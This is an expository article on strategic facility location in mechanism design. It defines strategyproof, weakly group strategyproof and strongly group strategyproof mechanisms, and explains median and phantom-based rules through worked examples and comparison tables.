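# Strategyproof and group strategyproof mechanisms for facility location: the definitions and how they differ

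## How a facility is placed from reported locations

Strategic facility location is the problem of choosing a site for a shared facility when only the future users know where they are, and any of them may lie about it to bring the facility closer. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that studies rules for group decisions among people with private information. The facility may be physical, such as a library or a bus stop, but it doesn't have to be. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classroom's temperature, and *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz) gives that of a national income tax rate. In both cases the group must choose a single point on a scale, and each person wants it to be close to their own ideal point.

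### Agents, reports and mechanisms

Each agent i, from 1 to n, has a true location x_i that only agent i knows. The list of these locations, x = (x_1, ..., x_n), is the location profile. Each agent reports a location, which may be false. A deterministic mechanism is a function f that maps each profile of reports to one facility location. The agents know f before they report, so each can work out the effect of a lie for any given reports by the others.

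To compare a truthful report with a lie, we write x_{-i} for the profile without agent i's entry. Then (x_i', x_{-i}) is the profile in which agent i reports x_i' and all other reports stay the same. When a group S of agents change their reports together, the profile is (x_S', x_{-S}).

An agent's cost is the distance from its true location x_i to the facility, or to the nearest facility if there are several. A false report can change where the facility is placed, but the agent's cost is still measured from x_i.

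A randomized mechanism turns the reports into a lottery over locations, and an agent's cost is its expected distance from the facility. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) allows lotteries over finitely many points, so the cost is the sum of each point's probability times its distance from x_i. Using expected distance as the cost assumes that agents are risk-neutral over distance. For example, an agent at 0 is indifferent between a facility at 1 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 2, since the expected distance is 1 in both cases.

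The definition of distance depends on the space. On a line, the distance between y and x_i is |y − x_i|. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, use networks of curves that meet at their ends. Agents and the facility may be anywhere along a curve, and distance is the length of the shortest path between two points. A network without cycles is a tree, and a network that consists of a single cycle is a circle. A circle can model a ring road, or a 24-hour clock on which people choose the time of a daily meeting. Someone whose ideal time is 23:59 likes 23:57 and 00:01 equally well.

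In the plane and in higher dimensions, distance is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Practical applications often arise in this setting, according to *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026). A general metric space covers all of these cases. It is any set of points with a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

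### Measuring a placement

The social cost of a facility location is the sum of the agents' costs, and the maximum cost is the largest of them. Alon and colleagues suggest that a town should care about the social cost when placing a library and the maximum cost when placing a fire station.

If three agents are at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, a facility at 1 gives them costs of 1, 0 and 4, for a social cost of 5 and a maximum cost of 4. No location has a lower social cost, because moving the facility a small step from 1 in either direction takes it away from two agents and towards one, which raises the sum by the length of the step. For the same reason, the median location minimizes the social cost for any odd number of agents on a line. The maximum cost is lowest at 2.5, halfway between the two outermost agents, because any other point is more than 2.5 away from one of them.

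For a lottery, the social cost is the expected sum of distances. For the maximum cost, Procaccia and Tennenholtz find the largest distance for each possible facility location and then take the expectation. Reversing the order can give a different result. Suppose the mechanism picks one of the three agents at random and puts the facility at that agent's report. The largest distance is then 5, 4 or 5, depending on which agent is picked, with an average of 14/3, or about 4.67. The three agents' expected costs are 2, 5/3 and 3, so taking expectations first would give a maximum cost of only 3, even though some agent is always at least 4 away from the facility.

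The table gives both measures for five mechanisms on this profile when all agents report truthfully. The number in brackets is the cost divided by the lowest possible cost, which is 5 for the social cost and 2.5 for the maximum cost.

| Mechanism | Facility at (0, 1, 5) | Social cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the reports | 1 | 5 (1.00) | 4 (1.60) |
| Midpoint of the outermost reports | 2.5 | 6.5 (1.30) | 2.5 (1.00) |
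| Agent 3's report, always | 5 | 9 (1.80) | 5 (2.00) |
| Random dictator: a random agent's report | 0, 1 or 5, each with probability 1/3 | 6.67 (1.33) | 4.67 (1.87) |
| Left-right-middle (LRM): either outermost report with probability 1/4 each, their midpoint with 1/2 | 0, 5 or 2.5 | 7 (1.40) | 3.75 (1.50) |

A mechanism's approximation ratio is the largest such ratio over all profiles, so one profile can only give a lower bound on it. The median's ratio for the maximum cost is 1.60 here but 2 at (0, 0, 1), where it places the facility at 0 and the agent at 1 has a cost of 1, while the midpoint would have kept everyone within 1/2. The median never does worse than 2, because any point between the outermost agents is at most the full length of that interval away from anyone, and the best possible maximum cost is half that length. Always using agent 3's report has a ratio of only 1.80 for the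 social cost in the table, but Rogowski and Dziubiński list the ratio of such a rule as n − 1. This ratio occurs when the chosen agent is at 1 and all the others are at 0, since the rule's social cost is then n − 1 and the best possible is 1.

The ratio divides a mechanism's cost by the lowest possible cost, which is zero when all agents share one location, so these profiles need a convention. Rogowski and Dziubiński avoid the division by requiring that the mechanism's cost be at most the ratio times the lowest possible cost. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, note that the mechanism's cost must be zero at such profiles and then set them aside. A mechanism with a finite ratio must therefore put the facility at the shared location. The constant mechanism, which ignores the reports and always uses the same site, gives nobody a reason to lie, but its ratio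 is infinite because it doesn't meet this requirement.

### Why lying can pay

Placing the facility at the midpoint of the two outermost reported locations minimizes the maximum cost when all agents report truthfully, but an agent can gain by lying. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show this with two agents, at 0 and 1. If both tell the truth, the facility goes to 1/2, and each agent's cost is 1/2. If agent 2 reports 2 instead, the facility goes to 1, which is agent 2's true location. Agent 2's cost falls to 0 and agent 1's rises to 1. The true maximum cost is then twice the optimum, even though 1 is the best location for the reports 0 and 2.

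An agent inside the group can do this too. With agents at 0, 1 and 5, the truthful midpoint is 2.5. The agent at 5 can move it to 5 by reporting 10, and the agent at 1 can move it to 1 by reporting −3. Averaging all the reports is no safer. The average of 0, 1 and 5 is 2, and the agent at 5 can move it to 5 by reporting 14. Hastings and Ivkov describe the same weakness in higher dimensions, where the location that minimises the maximum cost is the centre of the smallest ball containing all the reports.

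Payments could make the midpoint rule strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose that each agent pay the distance between the midpoint of all the reports and the midpoint of the others' reports. In the example above, the facility would be at 0 without agent 2. If agent 2 reports truthfully, it is 1/2 from the facility and pays 1/2, for a total of 1. If it reports 2, its distance falls to 0 but its payment rises to 1, so the total is still 1. No other report gives a lower total, because the facility's distances from 0 and 1 always add up to at least 1.

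In many important settings, however, nobody can charge such payments. Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite ethical objections in political decisions, legal objections in organ donation, and security and banking problems on the internet. Nguyễn and colleagues add medical and public services as further examples. The literature on facility location therefore mostly studies mechanisms that only choose a location.

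### The median, and why a line helps

The median rule removes the incentive to lie without payments. It puts the facility at the middle report, and when the number of agents is even, Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the left of the two middle reports. If agent 1 is at 0 and agent 2 is at 1, the facility goes at 0. Agent 2 would like it farther right, but reporting 2 instead of 1 leaves it at 0. Agent 2 can move the facility only by reporting a point below 0, which takes the facility farther from agent 2. Agent 1 can't gain by lying because the facility is already at its location.

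With agents at 0, 1 and 5, the median rule places the facility at 1. If the agent at 5 reports any location from 1 upwards, the facility stays there, and if it reports less than 1, the facility moves left, away from it. Similarly, the agent at 0 can only move the facility right, away from itself. In general, an agent can move the median only by reporting a point on the far side of it, and the median then moves away from the agent's true location. Alon and colleagues extend the rule to trees. Their mechanism starts at any point of the tree and, as long as some branch ahead contains more than half of the agents, moves into that branch. It places the facility where no such branch remains.

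It is somewhat surprising that such a rule exists, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more alternatives, voters can manipulate every voting rule except trivial ones, such as letting one voter decide (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*). Their theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order, but agents who rank points on a line by distance can hold only some of those rankings. For example, two of the six ways to rank the points 0, 1 and 5 put 1 last, and no such agent holds either of them, because 1 lies between the other two.

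Preferences of this kind are single-peaked, meaning that an agent has one favourite point, its peak, and on each side of the peak prefers nearer points to farther ones. Distance also determines how the agent ranks points on opposite sides of its peak, which single-peakedness alone does not, as Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) explain in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*. For example, an agent with a single-peaked preference and a peak at 1 may rank 0 and 3 either way, but if it ranks points by distance, it must prefer 0. Its location then determines how it compares any two points, so by reporting one point it reports its whole preference.

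The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 to study committees that vote on quantities such as the school-leaving age. He showed that with an odd number of members, the median peak beats every other proposal in a majority vote. In the example, the agents at 0 and 1 prefer a facility at 1 to any point on its right, and the agents at 1 and 5 prefer it to any point on its left. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, also credits Black with showing that members cannot gain by misreporting under this rule. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, points out that Black assumed members would vote according to their actual valuations, so lying was not his main concern. Hervé Moulin made lying the central question in 1980, and identified every rule that uses only the peaks and gives no single agent a reason to lie. These rules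 include the median and many related rules.

Four more terms describe mechanisms:

- A mechanism is onto if every location is the outcome for some profile.
- It is unanimous if, whenever all agents report the same point, the facility goes there.
- It is anonymous if the outcome stays the same when agents swap reports.
- It is a dictatorship if the facility always goes to the report of one fixed agent.

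The median is onto, unanimous and anonymous. A dictatorship is onto and unanimous but not anonymous, and a constant mechanism on a line is anonymous but neither onto nor unanimous. Every unanimous mechanism is onto, but an onto mechanism need not be unanimous. For example, a rule on the line that places the facility one unit to the right of agent 1's report can reach every location, but when all agents report the same point, it places the facility one unit to the right of that point.

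A single agent gains nothing by lying under the median or a dictatorship. But agents can also talk to each other before they report. Whether a mechanism is safe then depends on whether agents might lie alone or together. For a group, it also depends on whether a lie counts as a gain only if every member ends up closer to the facility, or also if at least one does and none ends up farther away.

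## The three requirements stated exactly

Different answers to these questions give different requirements. Let cost(y, x_i) be agent i's cost under the outcome y, which may be a lottery. A coalition S is any non-empty set of the n agents. Its members agree on a list of reports x_S', some of which may be truthful.

- Strategyproofness (SP): for every profile x, every agent i and every report x_i', cost(f(x), x_i) ≤ cost(f(x_i', x_{-i}), x_i).
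- Weak group strategyproofness (weak GSP): for every profile x, every coalition S and every joint report x_S', at least one member i of S has cost(f(x), x_i) ≤ cost(f(x_S', x_{-S}), x_i).
- Strong group strategyproofness (strong GSP): for every profile x, every coalition S and every joint report x_S', if some member i has cost(f(x_S', x_{-S}), x_i) < cost(f(x), x_i), then some member j has cost(f(x_S', x_{-S}), x_j) > cost(f(x), x_j).

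Under SP, no single agent can lower its cost by lying. Under weak GSP, any joint lie leaves at least one member of the coalition no better off than if the coalition had told the truth. Under strong GSP, any joint lie that helps one member hurts another.

The coalition must be non-empty because weak GSP requires it to have a member who doesn't gain. An empty coalition has no members, so no mechanism could satisfy the definition if empty coalitions were allowed. Nguyen's *On Randomized Strategy-Proof Mechanisms without Payment for Facility Location Games* states this condition in the definition, while other papers leave it implicit.

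### What a counterexample looks like

A counterexample to any of the requirements consists of a profile, a coalition and a joint report. The requirements differ in what the joint report must achieve.

| Requirement | Coalition | What the joint report must do to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| SP | One agent | Lower that agent's cost |
| Weak GSP | Any | Lower every member's cost |
| Strong GSP | Any | Lower at least one member's cost and raise no member's |

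Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are at 0, 1 and 5. The midpoint rule places the facility at 2.5, but if agent 1 reports −4 instead of 0, the rule places it at 0.5. Agent 1's cost falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the rule is not SP. Agent 2's cost also falls, from 1.5 to 0.5, so the coalition of agents 1 and 2 is a counterexample to both weak and strong GSP, even though agent 2 still reports its true location. Agent 3's cost rises from 2.5 to 4.5, but GSP only considers the costs of coalition members. If agent 3 were also in the coalition, the same reports would not be a counterexample to either form of GSP.

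We can check a counterexample by evaluating the mechanism twice, once on the true locations and once with the lies, and comparing each coalition member's cost in the two outcomes, measured from their true location. Showing that no counterexample exists requires a proof, because there are infinitely many profiles and lies.

### Why strong GSP implies weak GSP, and weak GSP implies SP

A mechanism that satisfies strong GSP also satisfies weak GSP. If a nonempty coalition can misreport so that every member's cost falls, then at least one member's cost falls and no member's cost rises, which violates strong GSP.

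Similarly, an agent who gains by lying alone is a coalition of one in which every member gains, so every mechanism that satisfies weak GSP is also SP.

The three conditions are identical for a coalition of one. If the only member's cost falls, then every member gains, and it also holds that some member gains and none loses. An SP mechanism can therefore fail weak or strong GSP only through a coalition of two or more agents.

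Neither implication holds in reverse. Random dictator is SP on every network, but Alon and colleagues note that on some networks it is not weakly GSP. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025) point out in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* that the left-right-middle mechanism (LRM) is weakly but not strongly GSP on a line.

If a coalition's misreport violates strong GSP but not weak GSP, the coalition must contain an indifferent member, whose cost stays exactly the same. In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) observe that the weak and strong notions coincide if agents are never indifferent between two outcomes.

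In facility location, indifference is much more common with lotteries than with deterministic mechanisms. If a deterministic mechanism places one facility on a line, an agent is indifferent between the old site and a new one only if it is exactly halfway between them. For example, only an agent at 1 is indifferent between 0 and 2. With lotteries, an agent to the left of every possible site has an expected cost equal to the average site minus its own location, so it is indifferent between any two such lotteries with the same average.

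Agents may also have more than one favourite site. For example, an agent who wants to minimize its total distance from two properties, at 0 and 2, likes every site between them equally, because the total is always 2. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) studies agents who each control several locations, and finds that a family of median rules is weakly but not strongly GSP. These rules are strongly GSP if each agent has a unique best site.

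### Lies by agents outside the coalition

In the definitions, x_{-i} and x_{-S} are the true locations of the agents who do not deviate. The requirements also cover cases where agents other than i, or outside S, misreport their locations.

Suppose agent 3 is at 5, and agents 1 and 2 are at 0 and 1 but report 3 and 4. If agent 3 is truthful, the mechanism receives the reports (3, 4, 5), just as it would if the other two really were at 3 and 4. Under SP, agent 3 can't gain by lying in that case. Agent 3's cost depends only on its own location and the facility's, so it can't gain by lying when the other two misreport either.

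The same argument works when agents outside a coalition S make false reports r_{-S}. We apply the requirement at the profile (x_S, r_{-S}), which we can do because any location an agent can report could be its true location. In a more general setting, *Robust group strategy-proofness* (Kivinen and Tumennasan, 2021) also treats the two versions of SP, with truthful and with arbitrary reports from the other agents, as equivalent definitions.

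The argument doesn't extend to lies inside the coalition, because weak and strong GSP compare a joint lie with the outcome when all members tell the truth.

### Dominant strategies and strong equilibrium

A mechanism is SP if truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that no agent can lower their cost by lying, whatever the others report. Truth-telling doesn't have to be strictly better than lying. For example, a constant mechanism is SP because all reports are equally good for the agent.

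For groups, the usual benchmark is a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. According to *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2006), weak GSP requires truth-telling to be a strong equilibrium at every profile. Despite its name, strong equilibrium therefore corresponds to weak GSP, not strong GSP.

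Le Breton and Zaporozhets call weak GSP the most demanding conceivable definition of robustness against coalitions. This is true only among definitions that require every member of a coalition to gain, because strong GSP is more demanding. They warn that a failure of weak GSP is not always serious, because the coalition's plan may not be credible. If the mechanism is SP, each member does at least as well by secretly telling the truth while the others lie. This can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from an agreement that everyone is tempted to break. The coalition is a greater threat if its members can see each other's reports or punish a member who backs out.

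### The grand-coalition test

The coalition of all agents, known as the grand coalition, gives a quick way to refute weak or strong GSP. Call an outcome attainable if the mechanism produces it for some profile of reports. Then:

- If a mechanism is weakly GSP, there is no profile at which every agent strictly prefers some attainable outcome to f(x).
- If a mechanism is strongly GSP, there is no profile at which some attainable outcome lowers at least one agent's cost and raises nobody's.

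To prove this, suppose that y is attainable, meaning y = f(x') for some profile x'. When the true locations are x, all agents together can report x' and obtain y. If y lowers every agent's cost relative to f(x), then f violates weak GSP. If y lowers someone's cost and raises nobody's, then f violates strong GSP.

Every location is attainable under an onto mechanism, so an onto, weakly GSP mechanism on a line never places the facility outside the interval between the two outermost agents. If the facility were to the left of everyone, moving it to the leftmost agent would lower every agent's cost. A constant mechanism can place the facility outside the interval and still be weakly GSP, because no other location is attainable.

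A mechanism can pass the test without being GSP. The midpoint rule passes both versions, because moving the facility away from the midpoint always takes it farther from one of the outermost agents, but a single agent can manipulate the rule.

The test also applies to lotteries. Chan and colleagues use it to study strongly GSP mechanisms with three agents on a line, but the argument works for any number of agents. Suppose a unanimous mechanism produces a lottery whose average location is c. If all agents instead report c, the facility goes to c for certain. No agent's expected cost rises, because on a line an agent's distance to c is never more than its average distance to the lottery's sites. The expected cost falls for any agent with possible sites on both sides. A unanimous, strongly GSP mechanism therefore never randomizes between sites on opposite sides of an agent.

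Random dictator does this when the agents are at 0, 1 and 5. The facility's average location is 2, and always placing it there would lower the middle agent's expected cost from 5/3 to 1 and leave the other two agents' expected costs unchanged at 2 and 3.

### Choices behind the definitions

For randomized mechanisms, the definition depends on whether agents compare expected costs or the costs in each realization of the lottery. Most of the facility location literature uses expected costs. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (2026) calls randomized mechanisms that meet the expected-cost requirement "strategyproof in expectation" and uses "strategyproof" for deterministic ones. A stricter requirement is that no agent could gain by lying even if it knew the random draw in advance.

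LRM doesn't meet this stricter requirement, because an agent who knew that the mechanism would draw the midpoint could gain by lying. Suppose agent 1 is at 0 and agent 2 is at 1, but agent 2 reports 2. If the mechanism draws the midpoint, the lie lowers agent 2's cost from 1/2 to 0. If it draws the rightmost report, the lie raises the cost from 0 to 1. The midpoint is twice as likely as the rightmost report, so agent 2's expected cost is 1/2 with or without the lie.

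If a mechanism is strategyproof in every realization, it is also strategyproof in expectation, because a lie that never helps an agent can't help on average. The same implication can fail for group strategyproofness. Random dictator is a lottery over dictatorships, and each dictatorship is strongly GSP because the dictator can't gain and any change in its report would hurt it. But the agent who doesn't gain differs between realizations. On some networks, a joint lie can therefore lower every member's expected cost, so random dictator fails even weak GSP there.

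A similar problem arises when agents don't know each other's locations. Under SP, an agent has no reason to lie whatever it believes about the others. Kivinen and Tumennasan point out that GSP doesn't have this property, since it only rules out joint lies that help every member at the same actual profile. In *Robust Median Voter Rules* (2025), they apply this point to generalized medians, which take the median of the reports together with fixed extra points. These rules are GSP, but groups whose members have different beliefs may still agree to lie.

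When the facility goes to the median of three reports, two agents with different beliefs about the third can both expect to gain by misreporting together. Suppose agent 1 is at 4, agent 2 is at 6, and neither knows where agent 3 is. Agent 1 believes agent 3 is at 10, so it expects truthful reports to put the facility at 6. Agent 2 believes agent 3 is at 0, so it expects them to put the facility at 4. Each therefore expects a cost of 2. If they both report 5, the facility goes to 5 wherever agent 3 is, and each has a cost of 1. At least one of them has a false belief, but both are willing to agree to this if they can commit to it.

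A definition of group strategyproofness should also state whether side payments are allowed. If members can pay each other, a coalition can succeed whenever its total distance to the facility falls, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose five agents are at 0, 0, 1, 5 and 5, and the mechanism places the facility at the median report. If the agent at 1 reports 5, the facility moves from 1 to 5, which is 4 units farther from that agent and 4 units closer to each agent at 5. If a unit of distance is worth a unit of money to everyone, the two agents at 5 could each pay 2.5 to the agent at 1, and all three would be better off. Neither weak nor strong GSP excludes this deal, because both are defined by distances alone.

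Definitions also differ on whether every member of a coalition has to lie. This makes no difference for weak GSP, because truthful members can leave the coalition without changing any report, and the remaining members all still gain. It can matter for strong GSP, because the only member who gains may be telling the truth while indifferent members lie to help it. Barberà and colleagues define an intermediate requirement, which rules out only coalitions in which everyone lies, some gain and none loses. They prove that, for rules with two possible outcomes, this requirement is equivalent to strong GSP when there are at least three alternatives and each agent has at least two possible preferences in favour of each outcome.

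### What authors mean by "group strategyproof"

In facility location papers, "group strategyproof" usually means weak GSP. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, Alon and colleagues, and Nguyen all use it this way, as do Tang, Yu and Zhao in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018). *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (2025), which is about facilities that agents want to be far from, also uses the term in this sense.

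Papers on voting also use the term, but not always for the same notion. Manjunath (2012) uses it for the weak notion in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, while Barberà and colleagues use it for their intermediate one. Le Breton and Zaporozhets call the weak notion "coalitional strategyproofness". The table lists the terms used in five papers that describe both notions.

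| Paper | Term for weak GSP | Term for strong GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Procaccia and Tennenholtz | Group strategyproof | (Strong) group strategyproof |
| Chan and colleagues | Group strategyproof | Strong group strategyproof |
| Manjunath | Group strategy-proof | Strong group strategy-proof |
| Kivinen and Tumennasan | Group strategy-proof | "Strong" group strategy-proof |
| Barberà and colleagues | Weakly group strategy-proof | Strongly group strategy-proof |

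The difference matters most for positive results. A mechanism proved "group strategyproof" in the weak sense may still fail strong GSP. Procaccia and Tennenholtz warn that some of their group results do not hold under the stronger definition, and Alon and colleagues warn that their group results do not hold under it. Impossibility results carry over from weak to strong GSP because every strongly GSP mechanism is also weakly GSP. For example, Tang and colleagues prove that in the plane, every deterministic, unanimous, weakly GSP mechanism is a dictatorship, so every deterministic, unanimous, strongly GSP mechanism there is one too.

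Weak and strong GSP are easy to confuse. Nguyen defines weak GSP, but a preliminary argument about deterministic mechanisms in the same paper uses a coalition in which one member's cost falls and the others' costs stay the same. Such a coalition violates strong GSP but not weak GSP.

### Should indifferent members count?

Procaccia and Tennenholtz defend the weak notion by arguing that, without side payments, an agent who doesn't strictly gain has no incentive to join a coalition. Alon and colleagues give the same reason. Like SP, the weak notion allows a lie to be exactly as good as the truth and relies on agents to tell the truth when they are indifferent.

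An indifferent agent has no reason to refuse to join a coalition either. The model counts only distance, so even a small consideration outside the model can decide whether the agent joins. If lying takes effort or carries a risk of being caught, the agent will stay out, and weak GSP is enough. If the agent likes another member or expects a favour in return, it will join. A very small payment would also persuade it to join, so the argument for weak GSP requires that agents can't make even small side payments.

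Strong GSP is the safer assumption about behaviour, but it excludes more mechanisms. Kivinen (2025), in *Robust group manipulation with indifferences*, studies the same trade-off for agents who are uncertain about each other's preferences. A strict requirement that covers indifferent members often excludes desirable rules, while a milder version permits some of them. The difference between the two requirements depends partly on whether indifferent members believe the change could not happen without them.

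## Checking that no single agent gains by lying

A mechanism that fails SP also fails both forms of GSP, so it makes sense to check SP first. Checking it from the definition means comparing each agent's truthful report with every possible lie at every profile. It is easier to fix the other agents' reports and look at which outcomes one agent can achieve.

### The menu test

Fix the reports of everyone except agent i, and let agent i's report r range over all locations. The resulting outcomes form agent i's menu:

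M_i(x_{-i}) = { f(r, x_{-i}) : r is any location }

The menu depends on the others' reports but not on agent i's true location. Weymark calls it an option set.

A mechanism is SP if and only if, for every agent i and all reports by the others, it gives agent i a point on agent i's menu that is closest to x_i. The menu consists of the outcomes that agent i's possible reports produce, including the truthful one. If it contains a point y closer to x_i than the truthful outcome, then some report r produces y, and agent i gains by reporting r. Conversely, if the truthful outcome is already a closest point on the menu, no lie can improve on it, because every lie also produces a point on the menu.

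The proof doesn't assume that locations lie on a line, so the test works in any metric space. For a randomized mechanism, the menu is a set of lotteries, and the "closest" lottery is the one with the lowest expected distance.

The mean is not strategyproof. If the others' reports add up to s, a report of r from agent i puts the facility at (s + r)/n, so agent i's menu of possible facility locations is the whole line. A truthful report puts the facility at x_i only if x_i equals the average of the others' reports. Otherwise, agent i gains by reporting n·x_i − s, which moves the facility to x_i.

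Under the median mechanism, no single agent gains by lying. Suppose n is odd, and let a ≤ b be the two middle reports among the other n − 1. If agent i reports a point between a and b, that point is the median. If agent i reports a point below a, the median is a, and if the report is above b, the median is b. Agent i's menu of possible outcomes is therefore the interval [a, b], and a truthful report always produces the point of this interval closest to x_i.

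The same argument works for a rule that picks the k-th smallest report. For example, if the facility goes to the leftmost report, each agent's menu is every point up to the leftmost of the others' reports.

Some menus have no point closest to the agent. Suppose there is only one agent, and the mechanism puts the facility at the agent's report r if r is positive and at 1 otherwise. The menu is then the set of all positive numbers. An agent at 0 can always bring the facility closer by reporting a smaller positive number, so the mechanism is not SP. In general, as Weymark notes, the menus of an SP mechanism on a line must be closed, meaning they include their boundary points.

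### Uncompromising mechanisms

The median's menus are intervals, so when an agent is to the right of the facility, the facility is already at the right end of the agent's menu and the agent can't move it by exaggerating. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a mechanism on a line uncompromising if, whenever the facility is at y and agent i's report is to the right of y, any other report by i at y or to its right leaves the facility at y, and the same holds on the left.

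Every uncompromising mechanism is SP. Suppose the facility is at y and agent i is to the right of y. Reports at y or to its right don't move the facility, so a profitable lie would have to be a report to the left of y that moves the facility to some y' to the right of y. That report would also be to the left of y', so agent i could report y instead and the facility would stay at y'. This contradicts the fact that a report of y puts the facility at y. A lie can therefore only leave the facility where it is or move it farther left.

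The converse requires another condition. Border and Jordan prove that if agents rank locations by distance, every SP mechanism that is also unanimous is uncompromising. Chan and colleagues state this as a lemma about all deterministic SP mechanisms, but they assume unanimity throughout their paper.

An SP mechanism is unanimous if and only if it is onto. Suppose the mechanism places the facility at p for some profile, and the agents then change their reports to p one at a time. At each step, p is on the agent's menu because the agent's old report produced it, and no other point is as close to the new report. The facility therefore stays at p at every step, including the last, when everyone reports p.

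Border and Jordan's proof of the converse first shows that an agent who moves towards the facility, without passing it, doesn't change the outcome. If no menu point is closer to the agent's old location than the facility is, the facility is the unique menu point closest to the new location. So a unanimous SP mechanism never places the facility outside the interval between the outermost reports. If the facility were to the right of everyone, all agents could move to the rightmost report one at a time without changing the outcome, which would violate unanimity.

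If the rightmost agent's menu had a gap between a and b, with the facility at a, the facility would jump to b as the agent's report moved right past the midpoint of the gap. The facility would then be to the right of every report, which is impossible. For an agent who isn't outermost, Border and Jordan derive a contradiction by moving the agents on its far side inwards, one at a time.

This gives a quick way to show that a deterministic, unanimous mechanism on a line is not SP. Under an SP mechanism, a very small change in one report either leaves the facility where it is or moves it by exactly the same amount. The mean moves by 1/n of the change and the midpoint of the outermost reports by 1/2, so neither is SP. Border and Jordan also prove that an uncompromising mechanism whose formula is differentiable everywhere must be constant or a dictatorship. Smoothing the median to remove its kinks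 would therefore make it manipulable.

### Generalized medians

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied agents who may have any single-peaked preference but report only their peaks. He proved that every SP rule that is also anonymous and efficient places the facility at the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points. A location is efficient if no other location would make some agent better off and none worse off. On a line, the efficient locations are exactly those between the outermost reports.

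If efficiency is not required, the rule is the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed points, some of which may be at plus or minus infinity. For example, if all n + 1 fixed points are at the same site, they outnumber the reports, so the facility always goes there. The fixed points are now called phantoms, after Border and Jordan's "phantom voters".

Suppose three agents report 2, 7 and 9, and the phantoms are at 4 and 5. In order, the five points are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the facility goes to the median, 5. An agent's menu is the interval between the middle two of the four points other than its own report.

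| Agent's location | Other reports and phantoms | Menu | Closest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4 to 5 | 5 |

The agent at 7 would like the facility farther right, but the agent's menu ends at 5. It could move the facility to 4 by reporting 4 or less, but that would raise its cost from 2 to 3.

Extreme reports reveal the phantoms of an unfamiliar rule. In this example, if one agent reports a point far to the left and the other two report points far to the right, the facility goes to 5. If two report far left and one far right, it goes to 4. If the rule is a generalized median, it must agree with the median formula with these phantoms at every other profile.

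The phantoms must not depend on the reports. If a rule for two agents places a phantom at the average of their reports, the median of the three points is always that average, so the rule is the midpoint rule, which is manipulable. Phantoms may depend on other information. Chan and colleagues study MinMaxP, which receives a prediction of the best location. MinMaxP chooses the prediction if it lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise chooses the report closest to it. This is the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms at the prediction. MinMaxP is SP however bad the prediction is, provided that the agents' current reports don't influence the prediction.

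If the rule need not be anonymous, there is one parameter p_S for each set S of agents, including the empty set. These parameters never increase when S gains members. The rule is

f(x) = min over all S of max{ p_S, the largest report in S }.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda interpret p_S as the power of the group S. If all its members report points below p_S, the facility can't be to the right of p_S, whatever the others report. Agent 1 is a dictator when p_S is minus infinity for every set that contains agent 1 and plus infinity for every other set.

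These min–max rules also include medians with unequal weights. For example, suppose there are four agents and the mechanism counts agent 1's report twice, so the facility goes to the median of five points. Agent 1's menu is the interval from the smallest to the largest of the other three reports, so this agent has more influence than the others but still can't gain by lying.

### Which preferences each theorem covers

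Generalized medians and min–max rules remain SP even if agents' preferences are single-peaked but not based on distance. Their menus are intervals, and an agent's favourite point in an interval is always the one closest to its peak, so the agent never has to compare points on opposite sides of its peak.

The theorems differ in which preferences the agents may have and in what they require besides SP.

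| Theorem | Preferences | Conditions besides SP | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moulin | Any single-peaked | Uses only peaks, anonymous, efficient | Medians with n − 1 phantoms |
| Moulin | Any single-peaked | Uses only peaks, anonymous | Medians with n + 1 phantoms |
| Moulin | Any single-peaked | Uses only peaks | Min–max rules |
| Border and Jordan | Distance | Unanimous (or, equivalently, onto) | Min–max rules that are onto |
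| Massó and Moreno de Barreda | Distance | None | Min–max rules, possibly with jumps |

Weymark shows that, for arbitrary single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule uses only the agents' peaks if and only if the set of outcomes it can produce is an interval. An onto rule can produce every outcome, so it automatically satisfies Moulin's condition that the rule use only the peaks.

The last row contains rules that the others exclude. When preferences are exactly distances and the rule is not onto, a menu may have gaps. Border and Jordan give an example that places the facility at 1 if anyone reports a positive location and at −1 otherwise. If someone else reports a positive location, agent i's menu contains only 1. Otherwise it contains −1 and 1, and the rule picks the one closer to agent i, or −1 if agent i is at 0 and indifferent. The rule is therefore SP, but it isn't uncompromising,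 because when everyone is at 0 and the facility is at −1, an agent can move it to 1 by reporting a location farther right.

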